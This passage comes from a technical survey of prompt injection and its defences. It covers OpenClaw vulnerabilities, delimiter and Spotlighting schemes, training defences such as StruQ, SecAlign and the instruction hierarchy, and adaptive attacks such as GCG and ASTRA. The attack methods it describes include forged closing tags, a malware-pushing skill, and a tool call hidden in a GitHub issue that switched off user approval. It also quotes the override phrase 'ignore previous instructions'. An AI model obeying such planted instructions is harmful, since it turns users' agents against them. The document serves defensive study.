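### Misplaced text in OpenClaw

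Such mistakes are on public record for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a person's computer and connects to their messaging apps. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 security advisories from OpenClaw's first months of heavy use. Only 11 concerned the context window. Four of those described outside data that could reach the model through Slack channel details, log headers, the names of linked resources or folder paths. OpenClaw's developers had designed these routes to carry information and hadn't considered that it might resemble an instruction.

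The Slack case is a placement error. Versions up to 2026.2.2 could include a channel's topic and description in the system prompt, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-24764 Detail*. Anyone who could edit the topic could therefore write to the most trusted part of the context. OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) gives a severity score of only 3.7 out of 10, based on the assumption that the attack is hard to carry out and does limited damage.

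OpenClaw also put the path of its current folder into the system prompt. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27001 Detail*, a folder name with line breaks or invisible formatting characters could break the structure of the prompt and add instructions. OSV's *CVE-2026-27001* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 8.6 under a newer version of the scoring system, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Since version 2026.2.15, OpenClaw has removed such characters from the path before adding it, but the path still goes into the prompt, and a folder name can contain a sentence in ordinary words.

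Suwansathit and colleagues describe log headers that entered the context word for word, but GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) describes a less direct route. An outsider who could reach OpenClaw's server could put text in the headers of a connection request, and OpenClaw wrote some of those headers to its logs. The text reached a model only if a model later read the logs, for example to find a bug. When the security company Eye Security planted text in the logs of a sandboxed copy, OpenClaw detected it and raised an alert. Text from a log that the agent opens should arrive as a tool result, so the flaw gave an attacker a way to get text into the context, but not necessarily in a privileged role.

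Malicious skills have also appeared outside the laboratory. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one on OpenClaw's public registry that claimed to fetch financial data. The skill's author wrote in its instruction file for the agent that users first had to install a helper program, which was malware. OpenClaw added the file to the context without distinguishing its author from the person who had installed the skill. The agent passed the installation advice on to the user.

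### Fixed delimiters

Even when the software puts every text in the right role, it often still has to show where outside text begins and ends within a message. The simplest way is to put a fixed mark on either side. A 2023 course on prompt writing, made in partnership with OpenAI, recommended this to help prevent prompt injection. In its example, three backticks came before and after a text for the model to summarise. The text contained a request for a poem about pandas, and the model described the request instead of obeying it.

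Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, pointed out that an attacker could type the same backticks that a developer uses to enclose external text, and so appear to end that text early. A developer can prevent this by deleting backticks from the input or by using a random delimiter, so Willison tried an attack that contained no delimiters. His text praised owls, gave a one-line summary of that praise as if the model had finished the job, and then asked for a poem about a panda. The model wrote the poem. This one example on a 2023 model doesn't provide a success rate, but it refutes the claim that delimiters keep a model from following instructions they enclose.

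Li and colleagues found that almost all the agents they studied separate parts of the context with XML-style tags, such as a pair around a skill's description. The tags are ordinary text, not special tokens, so an attacker who writes a skill can put a closing tag inside its description. The model may then treat the text after that tag as the agent's own instructions. The attacker ends with a new opening tag, which pairs with the real closing tag and makes the structure look intact.

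Tags can also fail in the model's output. Cline instructs models to write tool calls between XML-style tags, then searches their replies for those tags. In one test, Li and colleagues hid such a tool call in a GitHub issue. The user had warned the agent about injections and asked it to print any it found without following them. The model printed the hidden tool call, and Cline executed it. One of the resulting files contained an instruction for the agent to approve the attacker's future pull requests without review, and another turned off user approval for later commands. The model had recognised the attack, but Cline's code couldn't distinguish a quoted tool call from a real one.

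### Spotlighting

In 2024 Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed Spotlighting, a set of three ways to mark outside text more strongly. Each comes with an instruction that explains the mark and tells the model not to obey anything that has it. Applied to the sentence "Upgrade to version 4.", the methods give:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting: a mark at each end | <<Upgrade to version 4.>> |
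| Datamarking: a mark between all words | Upgrade^to^version^4. |
| Encoding: the whole text in another alphabet, here Base64 | VXBncmFkZSB0byB2ZXJzaW9uIDQu |

An attacker who knows the closing mark can defeat delimiting by writing it. Datamarking has no single boundary to forge, because the software puts marks between words throughout the outside text. If an attacker types a false ending followed by a command, the command is still marked as outside text. Encoding goes further by transforming all of the text before the model reads it. The model then has to decode the text, which only fairly capable models can do reliably.

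With the GPT models of the time, Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the attacks didn't adapt to the defence and Nasr and colleagues later got past Spotlighting with adaptive ones. The external text stayed marked, but the model still followed instructions in it.

Spotlighting remains attractive because a developer can add it to any model without training. However, how the agent handles marked text depends entirely on the model. In the bug-fix example, the maintainer's fix and the stranger's command would both have marks between their words, but the developer wants the agent to follow only the maintainer's fix.

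### Separators that an attacker cannot guess

Another way to repair delimiting is to keep changing the delimiter. For each request, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, picks a separator and a wording of the instructions at random from pools of each. An attacker who has studied earlier prompts therefore doesn't know which separator will close the text in the next one.

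The protection depends on how many separators there are. With a pool of 100, a single guess has a 1% chance of being right, and 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns the pool, perhaps because the software is open source, can include all 100 separators in one comment and be sure that one is right. A random 64-bit value has about 18 quintillion possibilities, which makes both guessing it and listing every possibility impractical.

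The software should generate the random value after it receives the outside text, so that the commenter can't know the value while writing. It also needs a new value for each tool result. Otherwise, an agent that quotes part of its context in a public reply might reveal the separator to someone who can still post another comment.

With these precautions, a program that looks for the exact separator will always find the true end of the outside text. A model may still treat a false separator as real, as some models in Chang and colleagues' tests did with another model's markers.

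Even a model that recognised every boundary perfectly could still follow instructions inside the quoted text. Willison's owl text, for example, contains no fake end marker. A random separator only makes the end of a text harder to fake. It has no effect on an argument, a false claim of urgency or a plausible new task within the quoted text.

A separator around the whole tool result leaves the boundaries between comments unprotected, unless the software also adds random values to the field names.

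### The boundary tags of A2AS

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to make this kind of marking an industry standard. The group behind it includes security staff from Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Google and Meta. Their software puts the user's commands in one kind of tag and tool responses in another. A tag can also include a hash to help detect altered text. A separate block of instructions tells the model to treat everything in the user and tool tags as untrusted and not to follow instructions from tools by default.

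In the published example, the user asks an email assistant for a weekly report, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward data to an attacker. The assistant leaves that email out of the report and mentions the injection. The design awkwardly puts the user's request in the same external category as the email, so the model itself must use the tag names to obey the request and ignore the email. The defence instructions are also in a user-role message, although Neelou and colleagues allow developers to move them to the system prompt.

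The A2AS paper claims that its instructions to the model significantly reduce the attack success rate, but it reports no measurements and lists benchmarking as future work. It acknowledges that models may interpret the rules differently, that small models may not reason well enough to apply them, and that attacks in images could get past rules written for text. For now, A2AS is a proposal for consistent labelling, and there is no evidence that its tags resist an adaptive attack better than Spotlighting did.

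### Filtering and fencing in application software

Two studies from 2026 report perfect scores for defences of this type, but neither tested a real language model, so the scores don't measure how one would behave with these defences in place.

In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) studied job applicants who hide instructions in a CV to get a better rating from an AI screener. He generated 104 synthetic CVs, 72 of which contained an attack. The attacks used nine techniques, such as white text, a font size of zero and invisible characters. Half used well-known wording, and the other half paraphrased it to avoid his filter.

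ResumeShield processes a CV in four stages. It discards text that a browser wouldn't display, cleans up unusual characters, removes phrases that look like instructions, and puts what remains in a marked block that the system prompt labels as untrusted data. Before adding the marks, it deletes any copies of them from the CV. Barach calls this last stage channel separation. He counted an attack as successful if the screener obeyed it, if it raised the score by more than 10 points out of 100, or if it improved the verdict to the most favourable one.

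| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 100% |
| Removing suspicious phrases only | 61.1% |
| Removing undisplayed text only | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Marked block only | 0% |
| Filters and marked block | 0% |

Barach's screener is a short program written to obey instructions outside the block and ignore any inside it, so the 0% in the last two rows is not strong evidence for marking. He acknowledges this limitation and expects a real model to respect the block only partially. He still concludes that separation beats filtering, but this also assumes that the model ignores every instruction inside the block. A real model might do worse with an unfiltered marked block than with filtered text, and only a test on real models could settle which works better.

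The filtering results are more informative because they involve actual text processing. Paraphrased instructions got through all three filters in 12 of the 72 attacks. ResumeShield's separate detector found 68 of the 72 and raised no false alarms on the 32 clean CVs. The four it missed were all paraphrased attacks in visible text. An applicant who wants to avoid both the phrase detector and the hidden-text detectors has to leave the instruction where a recruiter can read it. An attacker on GitHub runs less risk of being noticed, because the developer may never read the thread that her agent fetches.

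Alam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity*, place their defence at a gateway between an application and the model. The application sends its text in labelled segments, ranked in the order system, developer, user and retrieved documents. The gateway first gives the user and document segments a risk score based on suspicious phrases, which doesn't block anything by itself. It then looks for attempts to imitate a role, such as a line that begins with "system:", and can remove those labels. The last stage enforces the ranking. Let *F* be a list of forbidden phrases and *x* a user or document segment. The gateway blocks the request if

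some *f* in *F* occurs in *x*, and the request also has a system or developer segment.

Almost every deployed application has a system or developer segment, so the second condition is nearly always true. The priority check then amounts to searching the less trusted text for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The labels help because the same phrase in the developer's own text won't trigger a block, but the gateway can't detect a lower-ranked instruction that uses other words.

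Alam and colleagues tested the gateway on 150 requests they assembled themselves, 50 of them harmless and 100 with direct or indirect attacks. The gateway intercepted all 100 attacks and none of the harmless requests, with a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds. The comparison figure of 100% without a defence counts the attacks that would have reached the model, whether or not the model would have obeyed them. Alam and colleagues caution that the test set is small and that paraphrased or disguised attacks may get through.

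The gateway also checks one request at a time and doesn't yet follow text through tool calls or memory. If an agent copied a stranger's comment into a memory file in one session, and the software loaded that file as a system segment in a later one, the gateway would give the comment the highest priority and wouldn't search it.

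## Training models to ignore instructions in data

A separator or a role token protects an agent only if the model takes it into account. Ordinary instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, teaches the model to follow instructions wherever they appear. Researchers have therefore trained models on many examples in which a marked block of data contains an instruction that the model should ignore.

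### StruQ

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), a UC Berkeley project, combined this kind of training with a strict input format. An application sends the model a structured query with two parts, a prompt to obey and data to process.

The format comes from Alpaca, an early open dataset of instructions and answers. Alpaca introduces each part of the input with three hash marks, a word such as "instruction" or "input", and a colon. StruQ replaces these with five reserved tokens. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A new token has no learned embedding, so StruQ starts each one with the embedding of the text it replaces. Starting from random embeddings didn't work well because fine-tuning was too short to teach the model a new token.

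An ordinary program, called the front end, assembles the query. It deletes any text in the data that would produce a reserved token, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes. Without the repetition, an attacker could type one marker inside another, and deleting the inner one would complete the outer one. The front end also deletes every pair of hash marks, because Chen and colleagues found that attackers had some success using them in place of the real marker. This deletion would be a nuisance for a coding agent, since GitHub comments often use double hash marks for headings.

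The last step is fine-tuning. Let (*p*, *d*, *r*) be a training example with a prompt, some data and the right response, and let *p*′ and *d*′ be the prompt and data of another example picked at random. StruQ leaves half of the examples unchanged so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities. A quarter become

(*p*, *d* + *p*′ + *d*′, *r*)

with the second prompt planted in the data. The remaining quarter also contain false delimiters and a false answer to *p*, so the first task looks finished by the time the second prompt appears. Examples that have no data stay clean. The target is always *r*, the response to the real prompt. Nobody has to write malicious instructions for this, because any misplaced instruction will do.

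To test StruQ, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and planted in 208 requests an instruction to print a certain word. Before the defence, an attack that copied the real delimiters succeeded 96% of the time on both models. Afterwards, no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. The success rate of delimiters with a typo or a different number of hash marks fell from as high as 96% to at most 1%. So training can remove much of the confusion that Chang and colleagues exploited with imitation markers, at least for an attack this simple. The models' answers stayed about as good as before.

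Attacks optimised by computer did much better. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a second language model writes an injection and revises it based on the result. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appends a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps single tokens for ones that make the output the attacker wants more likely. It uses the target model's gradients to estimate how each swap would change that likelihood, so the attacker needs the model's weights.

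| Attack success rate | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B with StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

TAP often fitted the injection to the user's task. For example, when the user asked the model to execute the code in the data, TAP planted code that printed the word. A model that runs this code is arguably doing what the user asked, and it isn't clear that training should stop it.

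### SecAlign

StruQ's training minimises the loss −log *p*(*y*_w | *x*), where *x* is the attacked input and *y*_w is the desirable output. This makes the desirable output more likely but doesn't directly make the attacker's intended output less likely. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens there are *V*^*L* possible outputs of length *L*, so a model can learn to make one of them more likely while barely changing the probability of most others.

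Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore trained on pairs of outputs, one to prefer and one to avoid. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers already used to teach models which of two answers people like better. Two ordinary training examples are enough to build a pair. One asks for a Python function that tests whether a number is prime, and the other asks whether dinosaurs exist:

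| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Please generate a python function for the provided task. |
| Data, with the second example's question planted at the end | Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist? |
| Desirable output, *y*_w | The Python function |
| Undesirable output, *y*_l | No, dinosaurs are extinct. |

The undesirable output is simply the correct answer from the second example, so a program can build the whole dataset by joining strings. In 10% of cases it also adds false delimiters and a false answer, as StruQ does. The loss for one pair is

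*L* = −log σ( *β* log [π_θ(*y*_w | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)] − *β* log [π_θ(*y*_l | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_l | *x*)] )

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the whole input, including the planted question.
- π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to output *y*, and *θ* stands for the weights that training adjusts.
- π_ref is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before training. Comparing against it discourages the model from drifting too far.
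- *β* sets how strongly the comparison counts. SecAlign uses 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The two models are identical at the start, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the Python function by 2 and lowers that of the dinosaur answer by 20, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (2 + 20) = 2.2. The loss falls to about 0.11, mostly because of the change in the dinosaur answer. Similarly, on Llama-7B, SecAlign lowered the average log-probability of undesirable outputs to about −300 without affecting the desirable ones, compared with about −140 for undesirable outputs under StruQ.

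Chen and colleagues report that hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the best optimised attack succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 27% under StruQ and 89% without a defence. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the corresponding rates were 8%, 45% and 97%. They suggested that models secure against prompt injection "may be possible", but later attacks on the same models showed that this was too hopeful.

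### Meta SecAlign and its input role

The first problem appeared when the same group scaled SecAlign up to Llama 3.3 70B and tested the model on agent tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that the defended model completed only 6.2% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. The defended model's attack success rate was 0%, but that means little when it completes so few tasks.

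They traced part of the failure to the position of the planted instructions. SecAlign had always put them at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last instead of using roles to decide which to follow. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after several instructions in the system message, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty reply.

Meta SecAlign makes two changes to the training. It puts the planted instruction at the beginning of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in 45%, and uses false conversation turns in the remaining 10%. It also generates both outputs in each pair with the model itself, before training, instead of using an old dataset of answers from an early OpenAI model. The defended model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks with both changes and 15.5% with either one alone. When it was trained on answers from the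 much stronger GPT-5, it completed 57.7% of tasks, and the attack success rate on InjecAgent was 28.5%, compared with 0.5% when it was trained on its own answers. Training on another model's answers apparently goes partly toward copying that model's style.

The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% came from fixing two faults in Llama 3.3's behaviour, one of which was calling tools in a loop. Chen and colleagues couldn't determine why the defence fixed them. The gain shouldn't be credited to the defence in general, and on three other models the defence lowered AgentDojo utility by one to two percentage points.

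The format also has a data role, named "input", separate from the system and user roles. The agent software must put all external text in the input role, and the encoder must keep that text from escaping into another role. The model should then process the text without obeying any instructions in it. It can still process instructions as text. When Chen and colleagues asked for paraphrases of imperative sentences, the defended 70B model gave a correct one 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model, which tended to carry out the sentences instead.

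But in the bug-fix example, the developer wants her agent to act on one of the comments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Meta SecAlign cannot protect an agent that has to decide which part of its input to follow. The maintainer's fix and the stranger's command would both arrive in the input role, so a model that followed its training perfectly would at most report the fix to the developer rather than apply it.

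### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool results. They used synthetic conversations to train models to handle conflicts between these levels. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, the model was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini that year and later added the developer role between system and user.

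Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a newer version of this training, also from OpenAI, and define the hierarchy precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting from the top. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

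If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's request. If the user instead asks for a poem, the model should write one that doesn't contain the PIN.

Read literally, this rule is weaker against injection than StruQ's or SecAlign's. Suppose a comment on the GitHub issue asks the agent to apply the fix and also to send a file somewhere. The agent could do both, so the two instructions don't conflict, and the rule would allow the second unless a higher role had forbidden it. OpenAI's Model Spec covers this case with a separate default under which models treat instructions in tool results as information. However, unlike a flat ban on instructions in data, a hierarchy lets the agent use an instruction from the thread when the developer asks it to.

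Guo and colleagues designed their training tasks to be easy apart from the conflict between instructions. Each task has a simple higher-ranked rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a password secret, and a short Python program that checks whether the response obeyed it. They avoided using a language model as the judge because the model being trained can learn to produce bad responses that the judge accepts. Some tasks only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential, and refusing these counts as a failure. Without them, a model could score well by refusing everything that mentions a password.

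An attacker model writes the conflicting message. It tries a draft on the current version of the model in training and uses the checker's result to revise it, repeating this until it settles on one or runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that passed the check more likely. The attacks get harder as training goes on because the attacker has to beat an improving model.

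Guo and colleagues applied this to GPT-5-Mini. Across 16 tests, the share of responses that kept to the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal test of injections against agents, with a fixed list of attacks, resistance rose from 44% to 100%, but on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%. Handling of conflicts between system and developer messages did not improve. The new model's answers were also slightly less popular, with their win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model falling from 71% to 66%.

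The conflicts used in training still seem to leave gaps. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) split tasks into goals and constraints and found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contain no conflicts between two goals. A banned word is a constraint on how to do a task, whereas an injection often tries to replace the task. Training on goal-goal conflicts made Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B follow the hierarchy better on unfamiliar tasks and barely changed their average utility on eight benchmarks. Adding these examples to the existing training sets also helped.

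### Labels inside the model's representation

With ordinary role tokens, a model sees the label once, at the start of a message, and has to carry it forward over thousands of tokens. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, attaches the label to every token instead. The model learns one extra list of numbers for each role and adds it to the embedding:

input for token *i* = embedding of token *i* + embedding of its role

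The word "delete" then enters the model as a different list of numbers in a web page than in a user's request. The agent software assigns the role, so an attacker can't change the role's contribution to those numbers by typing different words.

ASIDE (Zverev et al., 2025) makes the same distinction by rotating the embeddings of data by 90 degrees and leaving those of instructions unchanged. It splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and replaces each pair (*a*, *b*) with (−*b*, *a*). The rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, since *a* × (−*b*) + *b* × *a* = 0 for each pair. The rotation also keeps the angles between data embeddings the same, which preserves their relations to each other. It is fixed and adds no parameters to learn, but the model still needs fine-tuning to use it.

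These methods are harder to imitate than a delimiter, but they have the same limitations as any label. If the developer pastes the thread into her request, every word of it gets the user's embedding. If the agent fetches the thread, the maintainer's comment and the stranger's get the same label. The label is also added only at the first layer, and researchers use role probes to study whether it still matters several layers later.

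DefensiveTokens also change the input embeddings, but they don't label anything. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, put five artificial tokens in front of the whole input and trained only their embeddings, about 20,000 numbers in total. The loss is StruQ's, with the new tokens *t* joined to the input *x*:

*L*(*t*) = −log *p*(*y* | [*t*; *x*])

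The model's own weights stay frozen, so a developer who doesn't need the added security can leave out the five tokens and get the original model back. On the largest of five benchmarks, hand-written attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on average across four small models, about the same as with full fine-tuning. GCG succeeded 48.8% of the time, down from 95.2%. Surprisingly, five tokens achieve roughly what retraining the model does. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts how a model uses a distinction it can already make, though that is only a guess.

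A developer who rents a closed model can't use any of these methods, because they require access to the model's weights or embeddings. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a second, smaller model to delete injected instructions before the main model reads the data. This filter also receives the user's request, so it can keep harmless imperatives such as the items on a to-do list. Average attack success fell from over 40% to about 2%, and utility fell by about 1%. Wang and colleagues didn't test optimised attacks, arguing that they are hard to mount against closed models.

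### Adaptive attacks on StruQ and SecAlign

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, suspected that SecAlign's low attack success rates partly reflected a weak attack. They compared GCG with a version that picked its candidate tokens at random instead of by gradient. Averaged over 50 test cases, the random version did about as well, and a lucky starting string mattered more than the gradients.

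Their own attack, ASTRA, aims at attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, which add up to 1 over the whole context. If *J* is the set of positions that hold the attacker's instruction and *A*[*n*][*j*] is the weight that a head gives to position *j* from the last position *n*, ASTRA tries to reduce

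1 − Σ *A*[*n*][*j*], summed over all *j* in *J*

This reaches zero when the head attends only to the attacker's instruction. A model in that state would have no competing instruction to follow. ASTRA weights each head by how much small changes in it affect the attacker's target word, and drops the least influential 75% of heads. It optimizes attention for the first 350 steps and runs ordinary GCG for the last 150.

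The threat model is generous to the attacker, who has the model's weights, knows how the front end filters text, and knows the entire context, including the user's request. Pandya and colleagues call this "often unrealistic", though SecAlign's developers had tested under the same assumption. The attacker gets 500 steps with 512 candidate strings each, or 256,000 trials per test case. The goal is still to make the model print one fixed word. These are the success rates against SecAlign on 40 test cases:

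| Optimised tokens | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, ASTRA | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Plain GCG with 20 tokens, the budget SecAlign's developers used, already succeeded on Mistral far more often than the 1% they reported. Adding five tokens nearly tripled ASTRA's success on Llama 3. A web page or a GitHub comment has room for thousands of tokens, so a defence that depends on the attacker using 20 offers little protection. Pandya and colleagues recommend that researchers report how attack success grows with the token budget, rather than results for a single budget.

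StruQ did worse, with the attacks breaking 95% of the 40 cases on Mistral and 78% on Llama 3. GCG alone broke 28 and 23 cases respectively, and ASTRA then broke 10 and 8 of the rest. The sample is small and excludes another 10 cases that needed too much memory, but the gap between these figures and the original ones is too large to be due to chance.

Meta SecAlign has the same weakness. In its developers' tests, GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70B model, which is the one capable enough for agent work, and 20.7% against the 8B model. The developers also list the search-based attack that Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025 among those that still defeat their model. Nasr and colleagues got past most of the 12 defences they tested, and they also showed that an attacker can use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes injections and learns from the ones that work.

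### Why different kinds of attack give different figures

A defended model's attack success rate can vary widely with the attack. For StruQ on Llama-7B, it is at most 1% for hand-written attacks, 9% for TAP and 58% for GCG. These attacks use different information. The hand-written attacks use the same text for every target and are not adjusted when they fail. TAP is a black-box attack, which uses only the model's replies but can adapt to each request. GCG and ASTRA are white-box attacks, which can use the model's weights to find gibberish-like strings that no person would think of trying.

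White-box attack success rates depend on the quality of the search, so they are not a true worst case, though they are often treated as one. GCG succeeded 1% of the time against SecAlign, but ASTRA succeeded more often against the same model. People can also find attacks that a gradient search misses, because a search that changes one token at a time is unlikely to produce a plausible story. Damianakis and Psounis compared public benchmarks with LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack an email assistant, and found that competitors favoured kinds of attack that are rare in the benchmarks.

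The unit of counting makes as much difference as the attacker. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a similar contest achieved their goal, which sounds reassuring until one remembers that an attacker can submit many. Guo and colleagues measured both rates. They hired 127 people across the United States and offered a bounty, usually $510, to share among those who broke a given model on a given type of task:

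| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| The same after IH-Challenge training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second check on each reply | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training clearly helped, since people tried harder and succeeded less. But the tasks were of the same types as in training, with rules such as keeping a PIN secret, and did not involve agents working with web pages and email. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against the improved model, which they kept fixed. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing, though more slowly when each reply went through a second check.

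### Frontier models

For the large commercial models, no outsider can run a white-box attack, and vendors seldom reveal how much of the protection comes from training and how much from software around the model. Meta SecAlign's developers tested four of them by returning planted text from a dummy tool. The most recent of the four were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which OpenAI and Google have since followed with newer models. The attacks were static, meaning that nobody adapted them to the model under test:

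| Test | Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | Llama 3.3 70B, Meta SecAlign | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 92.8% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| InjecAgent, attack success | 53.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| WASP (web browsing), attack fully succeeds | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| SEP (extra instructions in data), attack success | 99.7% | 4.0% | 52.6% | 74.6% |

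Both commercial models look nearly immune on the three agent benchmarks, but they fail more than half the time on SEP, which tests whether a model follows an unrelated instruction in a piece of text. A likely explanation is that they have learned to recognise harmful actions, such as sending money to a stranger, more than they have learned to separate instructions from data. If so, an attacker whose request looks innocent, such as a request to install a particular version of a library, would succeed more often than the agent benchmarks suggest.

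Frontier agents do worse against adaptive attacks. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5 cited by Narisetty and colleagues, attackers succeeded within a hundred attempts in most cases, though the tests covered only coding agents. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks would not have predicted this result. Nor would it predict how well an agent resists false data. Choi and colleagues found high success rates for attacks that used false data, even though the rates for instruction injection were near zero.

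According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI has publicly taken the same view as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. Meta SecAlign's developers also consider it unsolved, and they list several attacks they haven't tested or can't stop. These include injections spread over many messages that reinforce one another, and text hidden in images, which has already worked against their defended version of Qwen3.6-27B.

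## How models recognise roles

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model might ignore a planted command. With role perception, the model ignores the command because it arrived in a tool result, which has no authority. With attack memorisation, the model ignores it because it resembles attacks seen in training, such as requests to upload a password file. Most benchmarks can't distinguish the two, but an attacker can by rewording the command, which may get past a model that has memorised attacks but would not get past one that perceives roles.

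### Measuring separation from a model's answers

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a measure that needs only a model's outputs. They treat the model as a function *g* with two inputs, instructions and data. Let *s* be a task, *d* the data for it and *x* an extra request. The separation score is

sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

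where *D* is any measure of how much two sets of possible outputs differ, and E is the average over many examples. A model that simply joins its two inputs behaves the same way wherever *x* is, so it scores zero. A model that carries out *x* only when it is among the instructions scores high.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose extra requests with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the extra request is for the name for a group of crows. If the reply contains "murder", the model has almost certainly answered the extra request. Their dataset, SEP, has 9,160 such examples. They test each one twice, once with the extra request in the instructions and once in the data.

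Suppose a model gives the answer word in 80 of 100 examples when the request is in the instructions. In 60 of those 80, it also gives the word when the request is in the data. Its separation score is 20/80, or 25%, and its utility score is 80%.

GPT-4 scored 20.8% for separation, and Llama 3 8B scored 30.8%. Gemma-2B scored highest of the nine models, at 73.2%, but it answered the extra request only 36.7% of the time when it was supposed to. Within a model family, the more capable model usually had the lower separation score. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to do two tasks in one reply, which would inflate their separation scores. Fine-tuning raised the average separation score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility score fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

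The test put these models at a disadvantage, because none of them had a role for data. Zverev and colleagues put the data in the user message, where models learn to follow requests. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also did poorly on SEP when the test's data came from a tool.

Scoring by a single word can make a model look worse or better at separation than it is. *SecOPD* (2026) points out that the word can appear inside another word, or in a reply that quotes the request without following it, so it adds a language model as a judge. A model that refuses everything can also look perfectly separated, because it never produces the word. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore also checks how often the model gives a real reply. Its trained models followed 11.8% to 13.9% of the extra requests, about a fifth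 of the rate before training, and still gave a real reply more than 94% of the time.

Outputs alone don't show why a model followed a planted request. It may have attributed the request to the user, or it may have identified the correct source and followed the request anyway. To tell which happened, researchers have to look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer.

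### How a role probe works

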